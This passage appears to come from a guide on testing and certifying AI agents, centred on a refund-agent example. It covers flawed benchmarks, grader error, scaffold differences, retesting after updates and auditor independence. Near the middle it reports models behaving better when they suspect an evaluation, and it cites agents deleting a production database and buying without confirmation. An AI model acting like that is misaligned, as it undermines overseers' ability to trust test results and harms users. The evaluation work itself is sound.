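Faulty answer keys can leave the robustness ratio unchanged because they lower both success rates by the same proportion. Suppose an agent truly succeeds on 90% of ordinary tasks and 81% of rephrased ones, but half of the keys reject every answer. Its measured rates are 45% and 40.5%, and the ratio between them is still 0.9. A faulty key also tends to fail the agent on every run, which the consistency formula counts as perfect consistency. An assessor who looked only at robustness and consistency would miss the problem, so clean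 accuracy is a better measure for finding faulty keys.

Benchmark errors distort scores more when the measure requires success on every run. Kirgis and colleagues found that errors and ambiguities in τ-bench's airline tasks led to scores that understated by nearly 50% how often leading agents complete a task five times out of five. Some of the errors came from the language model that plays the customer. If it gives wrong information in 10% of conversations, a flawless agent will complete all five runs on only 59% of tasks.

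Test items can be flawed even after careful review. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, and a model passes a problem if its code passes a set of hidden tests. Three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later review, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. In one, the hidden tests call a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution with a different function name fails.

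The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3, a strong model, often failed, where one would expect more faulty items. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. OpenAI did not audit the problems that o3 solved every time, so the figure is little evidence about tests that accept bad code.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. A high score therefore does not prove that the tasks are good. The best pass rate had meanwhile reached 80.3%, so if 30% of tasks are broken, at least a tenth of all tasks must be both broken and passed.

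Several trial runs reveal faulty items before the real test starts:

| Trial run | Expected verdict | What the opposite verdict means |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution | Pass | The answer key or the test set-up is broken |
| An agent that does nothing | Fail | The grader rewards inaction |
| A correct solution by another route | Pass | The grader is too strict |
| A solution with one planted error | Fail | The grader is too lenient |
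| The same solution again | Same as before | The grader or the test set-up is unstable |

*Veritas* (2026), which builds and tests graders for agent tasks, found many problems with such runs. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the reference solutions to 22 of 66 tasks failed those tasks' own tests, and ten more produced no verdict. The cause may be the test environment that *Veritas* used rather than the tasks themselves, but an assessor would have to exclude those tasks either way. In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the correct solution to 24 of 146 airline and banking tasks leaves the database unchanged, so the grader could not tell a correct run from one that did nothing.

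The refund agent's test has the same weakness. When no refund is due, no money should move, but none moves if the agent crashes either. The grader must therefore check that the customer received a refusal or that the case reached staff.

Trial runs can't settle whether a difficult item is fair, so people still have to attempt some of the difficult items. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a set of customer service tasks with emotional users, reports a manual review of all 580 tasks that led to corrections in 101. A person also completed selected tasks that every model had failed in every trial, so those failures were not due to impossible tasks.

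The assessor should finish this work before seeing the candidate's results. Reviewing only the failures afterwards removes errors that lowered the score but leaves those that raised it, so the score can only go up. If a suspicious item turns up later, the assessor should examine a random sample of passes with the same care.

### Changes that alter more than they should

A robustness test compares a system's behaviour on a task with its behaviour on a changed version of that task. The comparison is valid only if the correct outcome of the changed version is known and the system can still reach it.

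Paraphrases can lose information without anyone noticing. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, a customer books a flight with three checked bags and would like to leave after 11 a.m. GPT-4o's rewrite mentions three bags but doesn't say they are checked, and it turns the preferred departure time into a strict condition. Rabanser and colleagues describe all versions as keeping the exact meaning. Their automatic clean-up, which removes stray formatting and versions shorter than ten characters, would not catch either change. The example uses heavier rewording than their main results, but the same clean-up applies to both.

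Such slips can change whether a system is certified. If 4% of the refund agent's rephrased requests have changed in meaning and the old key rejects the right response to them, an agent that handles 98% of requests correctly will score about 94% and miss a pass mark of 95%. The assessor can find these cases by asking two people who have not seen the original request to write down the correct outcome for the new one. If their answers differ from the key, the paraphrase is faulty. The two people should then compare the new request with the original to check for added hints, which make the task easier.

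Removing information may make the task unsolvable. If a customer leaves out the order number, the agent should ask for it, but it can succeed only if the simulated customer can answer. The simulated users in the tests by Xu and colleagues could answer such questions.

A language model wrote the paper's altered tasks, and a second one had to confirm, among other things, that the goal was unchanged. It is easy to change the goal by mistake. In one of the paper's illustrations, a user who originally wanted a code change on the branch "main" now asks for it on "release". An agent that follows the new request would work on "release", and a grader using the original answer key would fail it. This edit is invalid under the paper's own rule, which excludes any edit that makes a different answer correct.

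When an altered task failed a check, the first model wrote a new one. The share of accepted tasks that are invalid depends on how often the first model writes invalid drafts. Suppose the checker accepts every valid draft and 10% of invalid ones. If 20% of drafts are invalid, about 2.4% of accepted tasks will be invalid. If 80% of drafts are invalid, about 29% of accepted tasks will be. Assessors should therefore record the rejection rate for each kind of change and have people inspect the accepted tasks for those with high rates.

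The name of a change may also be broader than what was tested. Xu and colleagues define their "incorrect" type as false, inconsistent or incompatible information, but they instructed the model that wrote these changes to produce recoverable, human-like slips in spelling, naming or settings. An agent that copes with a misspelt tool name may still accept a wrong refund deadline, so a certificate based on such a test should name the slips and not claim robustness to false information.

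Haze added by software may not affect the pedestrian detector the way real fog does. The test specification includes both, so the assessor can compare the detector's results on each. If the detector finds 97% of pedestrians in artificial haze and 91% in real fog at the same visibility, the haze is too easy, and results based on haze alone should not count.

### Errors in grading

A program can read the payment records to check whether the refund agent paid twice. Checking automatically whether the agent explained a refusal correctly is harder, and testers often leave that to a language model. Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o to find and rate violations of safety rules, and they list this as a limitation of their study.

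A measure can be misleading even when the judge rates cases well. GPT-4o is instructed to rate the exposure of personal data as "high", with 6 to 8 points out of 10, but the formula then converts scores above 5.5 and up to 8 into "medium", with a weight of 0.5. A reader who sees "medium" in the results could easily underestimate how serious the exposure was, so the assessor should trace a few known cases from the log to the final score.

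Two numbers describe a grader's accuracy: the share d of real failures that it detects, and the share b of correct outcomes that it wrongly fails. If f is the system's true failure rate, the grader will report a failure rate of

F = d·f + b·(1 − f)

Solving this for the true rate gives

f = (F − b) / (d − b)

Suppose the grader reports failures on 5% of requests, detects half of all real failures and never marks a correct outcome as a failure. The true failure rate is then 0.05 / 0.5, or 10%.

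To estimate d, the assessor needs many outcomes that are known to be wrong. A good agent produces few, so the assessor can plant errors instead. *Measuring the Checker* (2026) planted 8,215 faults in graphics-processor programs for 235 problems and counted how many each checking method caught. Of these, 643 escaped every method except the one designed for that study. A method based on random inputs also wrongly rejected correct programs 107 times. For the refund agent, the assessor could take logs of correct conversations and insert a wrong deadline or a promise that the shop's policy does not allow. Planted errors may be more obvious than natural ones, so the estimate of d is probably too high.

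The estimate of d is uncertain, and the result should include that uncertainty. If the grader catches 50 of 100 planted errors, the 95% range for d is about 40% to 60%. A reported failure rate of 5% then corresponds to a true rate between 8.3% and 12.5%, before the assessor adds the uncertainty from the test itself.

A test that allows no failures also needs more requests if the grader misses some failures. With a grader that detects half of all failures, an agent that fails on 1% of requests has a 22% chance of getting through 299 requests without a reported failure, instead of 5%. Bringing that chance back down to 5% takes 598 requests, or 748 if the grader may be detecting only 40%. A grader that wrongly fails 1% of correct outcomes would make such a test reject most flawless agents, so people need to review every reported failure.

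The judge may also be less accurate on some kinds of change than on others. Typing errors and fragments that cause the agent to make mistakes might also cause the judge to make them. If d is 90% on ordinary requests and 60% on fragments, the agent will appear more robust to fragments than it is. The assessor should therefore measure d and b separately for each dimension that uses the judge.

### The system under test

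The scaffold around a model can change its score considerably. Suppose the model behind the refund agent succeeds on 60% of requests in the standard scaffold that the assessor uses for every product, but on 90% in its developer's scaffold, which keeps a running summary of each conversation.

Both results can be correct. The lower one allows a fair comparison with other models tested in the same scaffold, and the higher one shows what this model can do with its developer's additions. A certifier needs the result for the scaffold the shop will use, which may differ from the scaffold behind either result.

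Less visible differences between the test and deployment, such as in tools and time limits, can also distort the results. Among the published cases that Kirgis and colleagues collected, errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failed tasks in some evaluations, and supplying a missing tool often raised performance by over 10%. They also describe agents that lost points because a time limit interrupted them. If the refund agent has two minutes per request in the test but only 20 seconds in the shop, the test will overstate its performance. If the test environment lacks a tool that the shop provides, the test can understate it.

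Scores also stop being comparable over time when the scaffold changes. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, so a model's higher score after that date may come partly from the scaffold. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, results support a reliability claim only for the exact configuration being deployed, and the parts affected by a change to a prompt, policy, model or tool need new tests.

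The assessor can compare the logged configuration with the one in the shop, item by item, and rerun a sample of tasks in the shop's own environment. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the original test was run on a different system. For the detector, the assessor can pass the test pictures through the car's own camera software, because compression or resizing can remove a distant pedestrian before the picture reaches the model.

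### Distinct and complete dimensions

Two tests with different names may measure the same weakness, so a profile with six entries may contain fewer than six pieces of evidence. If results on two tests rise and fall together across many tasks, the tests may be duplicates, though even duplicates do not correlate perfectly when the system is erratic.

If two different tests correlate as strongly as two repeats of one test, the assessor should suspect that they measure the same thing. In GPT-4o's results on τ-bench's retail tasks, two runs of the same task had an estimated correlation of 0.42, so two repeats of the test with one run per task would correlate at only about 0.42. If the testers average five runs of each task, the expected correlation between repeats rises to 5 × 0.42 / (1 + 4 × 0.42), or 0.78.

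Xu and colleagues found the highest correlation between two families of changes, 0.66 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.81), for missing context and incorrect user requests, which have no obvious common cause. They ran every task only once under each change, so nobody can tell whether 0.66 is well below the maximum that run-to-run noise allows or close to it.

Researchers with many tests often use factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying qualities that would explain all the correlations among the scores. It might show that 12 kinds of change test only two things, such as checking information and recovering from errors. But factor analysis requires many systems, and robustness studies usually include only five to 15.

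Xu and colleagues have separate scores for all 12 families on both benchmarks for only five models. The scores of five models can show at most four independent patterns of variation, just as three points always lie in a plane. An analysis across those models would therefore find at most four factors, even if all 12 families measured different things.

Testing a few more models does not help much. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to 0.86. Among 66 pairs of unrelated tests, about three would appear significantly correlated by chance. Adding or dropping one model could change which tests seem to belong together. Estimating a correlation of 0.5 to within 0.1 takes over 200 systems, and more if many come from the same developers and share training data.

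Comparing tasks instead of models provides more data but supports narrower conclusions. Xu and colleagues calculated their intervals by repeatedly resampling the 25 tasks while keeping the same models, so the intervals show how much the correlations might change with other tasks of this kind, but not with other models. A certifier can use a task-level comparison for the system under assessment but should not assume that the next system will show the same pattern.

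Checking that the list of dimensions is complete is harder than checking it for duplicates, because the assessor can't correlate results with a test that nobody has thought of. One approach is to have someone outside the test team design a few extra changes and keep them secret until the other results are final. For the refund agent, one such change might be an order that arrives in two deliveries with different dates. If the agent reaches 95% on every listed dimension but only 70% on this change, the list has a gap, and the assessor should add the missing dimension before certifying anything.

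Passing the held-back changes is weaker evidence. If the outsider draws ten changes at random from a large pool and the system copes with all of them, it could still fail on up to 26% of the pool. A change is no longer secret after its first use, so the assessor needs new ones for each attempt.

### Predicting failures in use

There is little evidence on whether an agent with a better robustness profile will cause fewer failures at work, which is what a buyer wants to know. The studies by Rabanser, Xu and Kirgis and their colleagues all measure agents on benchmarks and do not track them after deployment. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, says it is very difficult to ensure that we can learn much from results beyond the settings tested.

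Rabanser and colleagues come closest to linking an assessment to real failures. In the three cases they discuss, an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. They match each failure to measures that could have given a warning, such as harm severity for the deleted database, and conclude that systematic testing could have revealed all three weaknesses.

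This is plausible, but it is not a prediction, because the cases were chosen after the failures and the three products were not tested. With 12 measures, one can find a match for almost any failure. The comparison also has no control group of products that would have scored equally poorly but caused no trouble.

Public incident reports rarely include how much people used the system, so they usually can't show how often it fails. Suppose one refund agent caused 40 reported incidents and another caused ten. If the first handled four million requests and the second 100,000, their rates are ten and 100 per million, so the agent with fewer reports has ten times the rate of reported incidents. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* therefore uses such reports to classify causes, not to calculate failure rates. It calls for registries that record exposure, such as hours of work or number of tool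 calls.

A study to settle the question would start with several dozen agents that do similar work for different companies. Assessors would measure each agent's profile, use it to forecast a failure rate under every condition, and deposit the forecasts with a third party. The companies would then log every request and the conditions under which it arrived. After six months, reviewers who had not seen the forecasts would classify the failures. The study would mainly compare forecasts based on the whole profile with forecasts based on clean accuracy alone, since robustness tests are worth running only if they improve the forecasts.

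The study would need about 29 agents to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between forecast and actual failure rates, and about 85 to have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. Each agent would also have to handle enough requests. At a failure rate of 1%, 10,000 requests produce about 100 failures, which is plenty, but a catastrophe that occurs once in a million requests would probably not appear.

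The study should include agents that would have failed certification. If only agents that pass take part, their failure rates will be too similar to show whether the test can tell better agents from worse ones. Companies could run the weaker agents in shadow mode, where the agent proposes decisions but staff make the real ones. An agent in shadow mode pays nobody, so the researchers would have to add a simulated payment tool to detect double payments.

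A single shop can run a smaller version of this check. The exposure-weighted sum in the earlier example predicted failures on 1.68% of requests, or 168 in 10,000. If that prediction is right, the actual number should usually fall between about 143 and 193. If staff count 400, they can use the log to find out whether rare conditions were more common than expected or the agent failed more often under them than it did in the test.

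### Familiar and recognisable tests

Published tests lose value as developers train on them. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact wording for some problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one of them, its reasoning referred to the later version of the software that introduced the option the hidden tests required.

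Perturbations can become familiar in the same way. Training the detector on foggy pictures is a sensible way to make it safer, and assessors should not object to it. But training that covers only the changes in the public test is too narrow. A refund agent trained on swapped days and months may still misread a two-digit year. A system that does worse on new changes than on published ones of similar difficulty shows signs of this problem, which is another reason to keep some changes unpublished.

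A system may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI found that after training intended to reduce covert misbehaviour, models remarked more often that they might be in an evaluation, and they misbehaved less when they believed they were. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore not carry over to ordinary use. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warns, in an open statement quoted by NPR, that evaluators are losing the ability to test models when the models believe nobody is watching.

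Knowing that it is being tested affects an agent's results on some dimensions more than others. An agent that misreads a date doesn't notice the error, so knowing about the test would help only if it then checked its work more carefully. This knowledge is more likely to distort tests of whether an agent respects its permissions or reports its own mistakes, because the agent can choose to behave well while someone is watching. If the agent does better in the test than on matched requests from real customers, the assessor should rely on the results from real requests, though an unrealistic test can also cause such a gap.

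### What imperfect tests can still do

Testing is still useful despite these problems. A double payment in the log shows a real fault in the agent's behaviour, even if the test is bad at predicting how many double payments the agent will make in a year. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, told NPR that evaluation results are among the industry's best evidence about the safety of its models. Mallen doubts how far results carry over, but he sees fairly strong evidence that current systems do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

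Test errors also often leave the ranking of very different systems unchanged. If a tenth of the answer keys reject every response, an agent that truly succeeds on 99% of requests scores about 89%, and one that succeeds on 70% scores 63%. The errors would matter much more when choosing between agents at 96% and 94%, or when a result is close to the pass mark.

However, failing an imperfect test can be more informative than passing it. In the earlier example, 80 of the 100 agents that apply for certification deserve rejection. A crude test that stops 70% of the bad agents and passes 90% of the good ones would reject 58 agents, 56 of them correctly (97%). It would pass 42, only 18 of them correctly (43%).

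Such a test works well as a first screen because it removes most weak systems cheaply and leaves the expensive checks for the rest. It can't justify a certificate by itself, and it could do harm if a shop took a pass as a reason to stop checking refunds. Faulty answer keys and unsolvable tasks mostly cause good systems to fail, which costs developers money. Lenient graders, familiar tests and an unrealistically helpful scaffold let bad systems pass, so an assessor with limited time should look for these problems first.

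## Writing, limiting and renewing the certificate

The people who rely on a certificate did not see the tests. If the certificate leaves out the version tested or the conditions covered, they can easily apply a sound result to a system that nobody assessed.

### What the document has to contain

The certificate needs version numbers for the model and every part of the scaffold, because a model's name alone doesn't identify the system. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes "configuration drift", in which a company keeps the same model but changes a filter, a tool or the rules for choosing between models, so that the audit no longer fits the product. If a supplier provides the model, the version number has to refer to a fixed copy, because the supplier can release replacements under the same product name.

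The certificate also has to list the operating domain, the dimensions tested, the range of severity for each, and the dimensions left out, with reasons. Otherwise readers may assume the agent passed a test that nobody ran. The results should include the full robustness profile with error margins, next to the decision rule the assessor fixed beforehand. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that reports of AI evaluations also include guidance on valid and invalid interpretations, an explanation of any differences from earlier reports, and a record of disputes. For example, if the provider blames three failures on faulty test items, the assessor can report the result with and without those items.

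Finally, the certificate should state what the assessor could inspect, when the certificate expires and which events end it sooner.

### A draft for the refund agent

In this illustrative draft, the agent meets a pass mark only if the lower 95% confidence limit of its success rate is at or above that mark. The assessor ran each request once, and the results are from the severity level at which the agent did worst.

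| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Refund agent 2.4; an annex lists the versions of the model, instructions, tools and other software |
| Operating domain | Refund requests in English to one online shop, for orders under €500 |
| Decision rule | The agent must reach all six pass marks |
| Assessor's access | Full logs and payment records; no access to the model's weights or training data |
| Not covered | Deliberate attack and combinations of conditions, which have separate reports; spoken requests, which the shop does not accept |
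| End of validity | After 12 months, or on any change to the model, instructions, tools, refund policy or customer groups |

| Dimension and severity range | Requests | Success rate | Lower 95% limit | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 1,000 | 99.0% | 98.3% | 98% | Pass |
| Rephrased requests: light rewording to fragments with typing errors | 1,000 | 98.0% | 97.1% | 95% | Pass |
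| New data formats: renamed fields, month before day, or both | 1,000 | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95% | Pass |
| Visible tool fault: one error to a lasting failure | 1,000 | 96.5% | 95.4% | 95% | Pass |
| Incomplete answer: one field to half the fields missing | 1,000 | 96.3% | 95.2% | 95% | Pass |
| Lost payment confirmation: a minute late or never | 300 | 55.0% | 50.1% | 99% | Fail |

The assessor can't certify this agent as submitted, which leaves three possible outcomes.

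The assessor can refuse the certificate and should give the failed dimension as the reason. The attempt counts towards the provider's total, so the next test has to be stricter. Refusal is the only option if the shop cannot change the software around the agent.

The assessor can restrict how the agent is used, with wording such as "certified to decide on refund requests, not to make payments". The shop would then remove the agent's payment tool, and staff would make every payment. Removing the tool changes the scaffold, so the tests have to be repeated. For example, an agent whose instructions still mention payments might tell customers their money is on its way when nobody has sent it.

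The assessor can also approve the agent on condition that people check the cases it handles badly. Under the arrangement described earlier, the payment software would block second payments and staff would handle every unconfirmed payment. The certificate would name the staff responsible and require payments to wait when nobody is available.

Staff make mistakes too, so they have to meet the same 1% limit on double payments as the agent, by handling 299 test cases without an error. Without such a test, the human check may be "rubber-stamping", as a respondent in the study described next called it.

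### What practitioners expect of an audit

Owotogbe and colleagues compiled requirements for robustness audits from published research and then asked practitioners about them. They selected 74 studies from 2,890 records and derived 43 requirements from those studies. They invited 1,720 people found through GitHub and LinkedIn and received 128 usable responses. Of the 5,504 ratings of the requirements, 81.2% were "agree" or "strongly agree". Comments led them to add one more requirement, for a total of 44 in 16 categories.

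In the study, 79.7% of respondents agreed that a policy should define what auditors may inspect. The study adds that the policy should state how long access lasts and how any restriction on access limits the auditors' conclusion. 83.6% agreed that auditors should reassess systems continuously or after relevant changes, though one respondent warned against doing so after every minor change.

The requirement on external components, such as a supplier's model or a cloud service, was added after the survey, so nobody has rated it. Two respondents had pointed out that auditors often cannot inspect such components. The audit should now identify them, assess how the system could be affected if they failed or changed, and state what the auditor could not examine.

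The study's main limitation is that nobody has tried the requirements in real audits, so it shows what practitioners consider sensible, not whether following the list leads to better decisions. About 40% of respondents had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness. The list is useful for checking an audit plan for gaps. It helps little in deciding what to drop when time is short, because respondents did not have to choose between requirements or consider a budget, and agreement with individual items ranged only from 72% to 88%.

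### Changes that require a new test

A claim about a deployed system can lapse without an obvious failure, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out for robots. Its list of relevant changes includes new models, tools, users and cloud services. For the refund agent, four kinds of change matter most:

| Change | Example | Dimensions to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | A newer language model replaces the old one | All, including consistency |
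| New tool | The agent can now issue vouchers | Tool faults, incomplete answers, lost confirmations, attacks, and combinations of these |
| New user group | The shop starts serving business customers | Ordinary and rephrased requests, requests outside the domain, attacks; also the exposure weights |
| Supplier's silent change | The order database drops a field, or the model changes under the same name | Data formats and incomplete answers for the database; all for the model |

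A model update affects every dimension because the new model may interpret the same instructions differently. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies, therefore requires them to retest every prompt after changing the model. Developers who also want to change the instructions should first test the new model with the old instructions, so they can tell which change caused a problem.

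To notice silent changes, the shop can run the same 200 ordinary requests every week. If the agent normally fails on 1% of them and failures are independent, an alarm set at six failures would go off by chance less than once a year on average. If the failure rate rose to 5%, the alarm would go off in about 94% of weeks. The set should also include some requests with tool faults and other changes, since a new model may do worse only on those.

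Only some changes justify a new certificate. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which concerns AI in government agencies, would count an update as material if it moves results by more than a threshold set in advance, changes which factors drive the output, or affects groups of people differently. These criteria are sensible for the refund agent too. But applying them requires testing the updated system, so nobody can use them to decide whether to test it.

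Under EU law, a planned change does not trigger a new conformity assessment if the initial one covered it. *Update Opacity* (2026) gives the example of periodic retraining for which the provider has defined in advance the permitted changes and expected shifts in performance. Meeting this condition doesn't prove that the retrained system is still robust. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) argues that the result for one trained version does not describe the next, and that the declared accuracy should apply to the training method. An assessor could have the provider retrain the system several times by the planned method and certify the system only if every version passes.

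### Full or partial retesting

Repeating the whole assessment in the draft takes 5,300 requests, while repeating only the test of data formats takes 1,000. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues for partial retesting, in which assessors re-examine only the parts of the argument whose object, conditions or assumptions an update changes. They can often reuse task definitions and scoring rules, but claims about a model's outputs need new evidence when the tested version changes materially. *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025), written for developers of medical AI, is stricter. It treats any modification as a new version and recommends applying all the original measures again.

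The two approaches differ less in cost than it seems, because the assessor can reuse the tasks and pass marks in both. Running the refund agent on another 4,300 requests then mostly takes computing time. Partial retesting saves much more for the pedestrian detector if a change to the camera requires engineers to photograph foggy streets again.

Trade-offs between dimensions weaken the case for partial retesting. Suppose developers rewrite the agent's instructions to help it with date formats, and this gives each of the other five dimensions an independent 4% chance of falling below its mark. An assessor who retests only date formats would then miss at least one new weakness in about 18% of such repairs. Interactions between dimensions weaken the case further. If the agent now looks up every order twice to check the date, it will also encounter twice as many database faults.

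Partial retesting is easier to justify when the changed part is clearly separate from the rest of the system. If the shop replaces its payment software, and the logs confirm that the agent still receives exactly the same messages, the assessor can retest only the payments. Rewritten instructions or a new model can affect every decision the agent makes, so they call for a full retest.

*Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) proposes a way to check whether an update stayed within its intended scope. Before the update exists, developers declare which decisions it may change. They then run the new version alongside the old one on real traffic and count changed decisions outside that scope, which the paper calls "leakage". Since a system's decisions may vary from run to run even without an update, they also measure how often that happens for comparison.

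The method does not need correct answers for every request, but it counts improvements as leakage and does not show whether the intended changes are good. Real traffic contains few rare conditions, and a refund agent that only runs alongside the old one makes no payments, so no payment confirmation can be lost. Leakage can show that a full retest is necessary, but tests of rare faults are still needed when the leakage rate is low.

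### Monitoring in use

Once the agent is at work, the shop can check the assumptions behind the certificate:

| Assumption | What the shop checks | What follows if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The shop runs the certified version | Version numbers in the logs, every day | The certificate is suspended until a retest |
| Requests stay within the operating domain | Languages, order values and customer groups | Staff handle the other requests, or the assessor extends the tests |
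| About 1% of payments lose their confirmation | The number of cases each week | The shop looks for the cause and checks whether staff can cope |
| Failure rates stay within their limits | Payment records and a random sample of conversations | The assessor retests the affected dimensions |

With 500,000 requests a year, about 96 payments can be expected to lose their confirmation each week. An alarm set to go off above 130 would do so by chance in fewer than one week in 1,000, but almost always if the true number doubled. Complaints are a poor substitute for counting lost confirmations because customers who receive a refund twice have little reason to complain.

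An alarm does not prove that the agent has become less robust. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend checking automated alerts before treating them as evidence, and logging the inputs, outputs, model version and settings involved. If lost confirmations double because of a fault at the bank, the agent may be no worse, but the staff who check its payments may no longer be able to keep up.

Monitoring reveals little about conditions that have not yet occurred, so the assessor also has to repeat the tests on a schedule. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new service for AI agents that combines an audit of a company's controls with technical tests that assessors repeat every quarter. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests matching the frequency of checks to the rate of change: yearly or half-yearly checks of an organisation's procedures, a check after each new release, and continuous checks of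 a system's behaviour. It reports no consensus yet on how large a change must be to require recertification.

### What the assessor can see

With black-box access, an assessor can only send inputs and observe outputs. White-box access also lets the assessor inspect the model's internals, such as its weights, and "outside-the-box" access covers documents, code, data and the developers' own tests. An assessor with black-box access to the refund agent and a test payment system can count double payments, but can't find out whether the developers trained the agent on the test requests or whether customers will get the same version.

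*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. At the lowest level, auditors work for a few weeks to a few months, mostly with black-box access, and accept much of what the company tells them without checking it. This would cost $300,000 to $600,000, by the paper's very uncertain estimate. The second level adds internal documents and staff interviews, takes months and might cost $1 million or more. The two highest levels need continuous access and could cost several million dollars a year, and the highest is not feasible today.

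A lack of time can limit an assessment as much as a lack of access. According to NPR, the nonprofit SecureBio had four business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before release and reduced the scope of its work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A certificate should therefore state how much time the assessor had and which tests it dropped.

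### Who pays and who checks the assessor

The assessed company usually chooses and pays the assessor. Even if the fee does not depend on the result, an assessor may fear losing the next contract if it refuses a certificate. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends moving to payment models that avoid this dependence. Providers could, for example, pay into a common fund, and a regulator could appoint assessors and pay them from it. Until then, the certificate should name the payer and state whether the client provides a large part of the assessor's income. Other industries often limit a single client's share to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees.

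An evaluator can have a conflict of interest without being paid a fee. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said in one of its reports that it takes no payment from AI companies. It added that receiving free computing and access to unreleased models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. NPR reports that the consulting firm Accenture will place evaluators inside Anthropic while another part of the firm promotes Anthropic's products.

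Accreditation makes gross incompetence less likely, but the accrediting body does not repeat each test, and it cannot supply robustness standards that do not exist yet. Desai argues that a check of this kind is necessary because six AI companies signed an agreement at the White House in September 2026 that calls for outside auditors or evaluators but does not define who qualifies.

### When two laboratories disagree

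Two competent laboratories can reach opposite decisions about the same agent by chance. In the draft certificate, an agent passes the test of incomplete answers if it fails at most 38 of 1,000 requests. An agent with a true success rate of 96% exceeds the 95% mark but passes this test only about 41% of the time. If two laboratories each draw their own 1,000 requests, they will disagree about this agent almost half the time. For an agent with a true rate of 97%, they will disagree about 12% of the time.

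Laboratories may also use different graders. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 graded its own answers about 11 percentage points more leniently than graders from other providers did, after correction for its general leniency. A second analysis gave a similar estimate, but its 95% interval included zero, so the effect may be due to chance.

There is little evidence on how often laboratories agree. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found only three published joint exercises by the international network of government AI institutes, from November 2024 to July 2025. Owotogbe and colleagues list agreement between auditors as an open question and propose that several auditors assess the same system independently.

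Such a comparison would be most informative if both laboratories first graded the same logs, then ran the same requests, and finally designed their own tests from the same robustness claim. Disagreement at the first step would point to the graders, at the second to the test set-up or chance, and at the third to the choice of tests.

### The case for outside assessment

An outside assessor is likely to have fewer conflicts of interest than the provider's staff and may think of failures that the staff overlooked. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) adds that outside firms can provide skills that many companies lack.

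Many who make this case have a stake in it. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. The British government wants to build assurance into an industry that can export. It estimates that the industry has over 524 companies and contributed about £1.01 billion in value added in 2024. Deloitte, whose business includes auditing, helped fund the study by Owotogbe and colleagues, though it had no part in the design or analysis. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but buyers should ask for evidence that outside assessment reduces failures, and so far there is very little.

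The objections concern the quality of such assessments more than the principle. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of hiring tools but seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. Few qualified people are independent of the companies they would assess, and Desai concedes that high prices could exclude smaller developers.

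Whether an outside assessment is worthwhile therefore depends on its cost and, as with pass marks, on who bears the harm. The refund agent's double payments would cost the shop €225,000 a year, which is less than the cheapest audit in *Frontier AI Auditing*. An audit of one shop's agent should cost far less than an audit of a leading AI company, but the shop could reasonably test for double payments itself. Pedestrians have a much stronger claim to an assessor whom the car manufacturer neither chooses nor pays, because they cannot inspect the manufacturer's tests.
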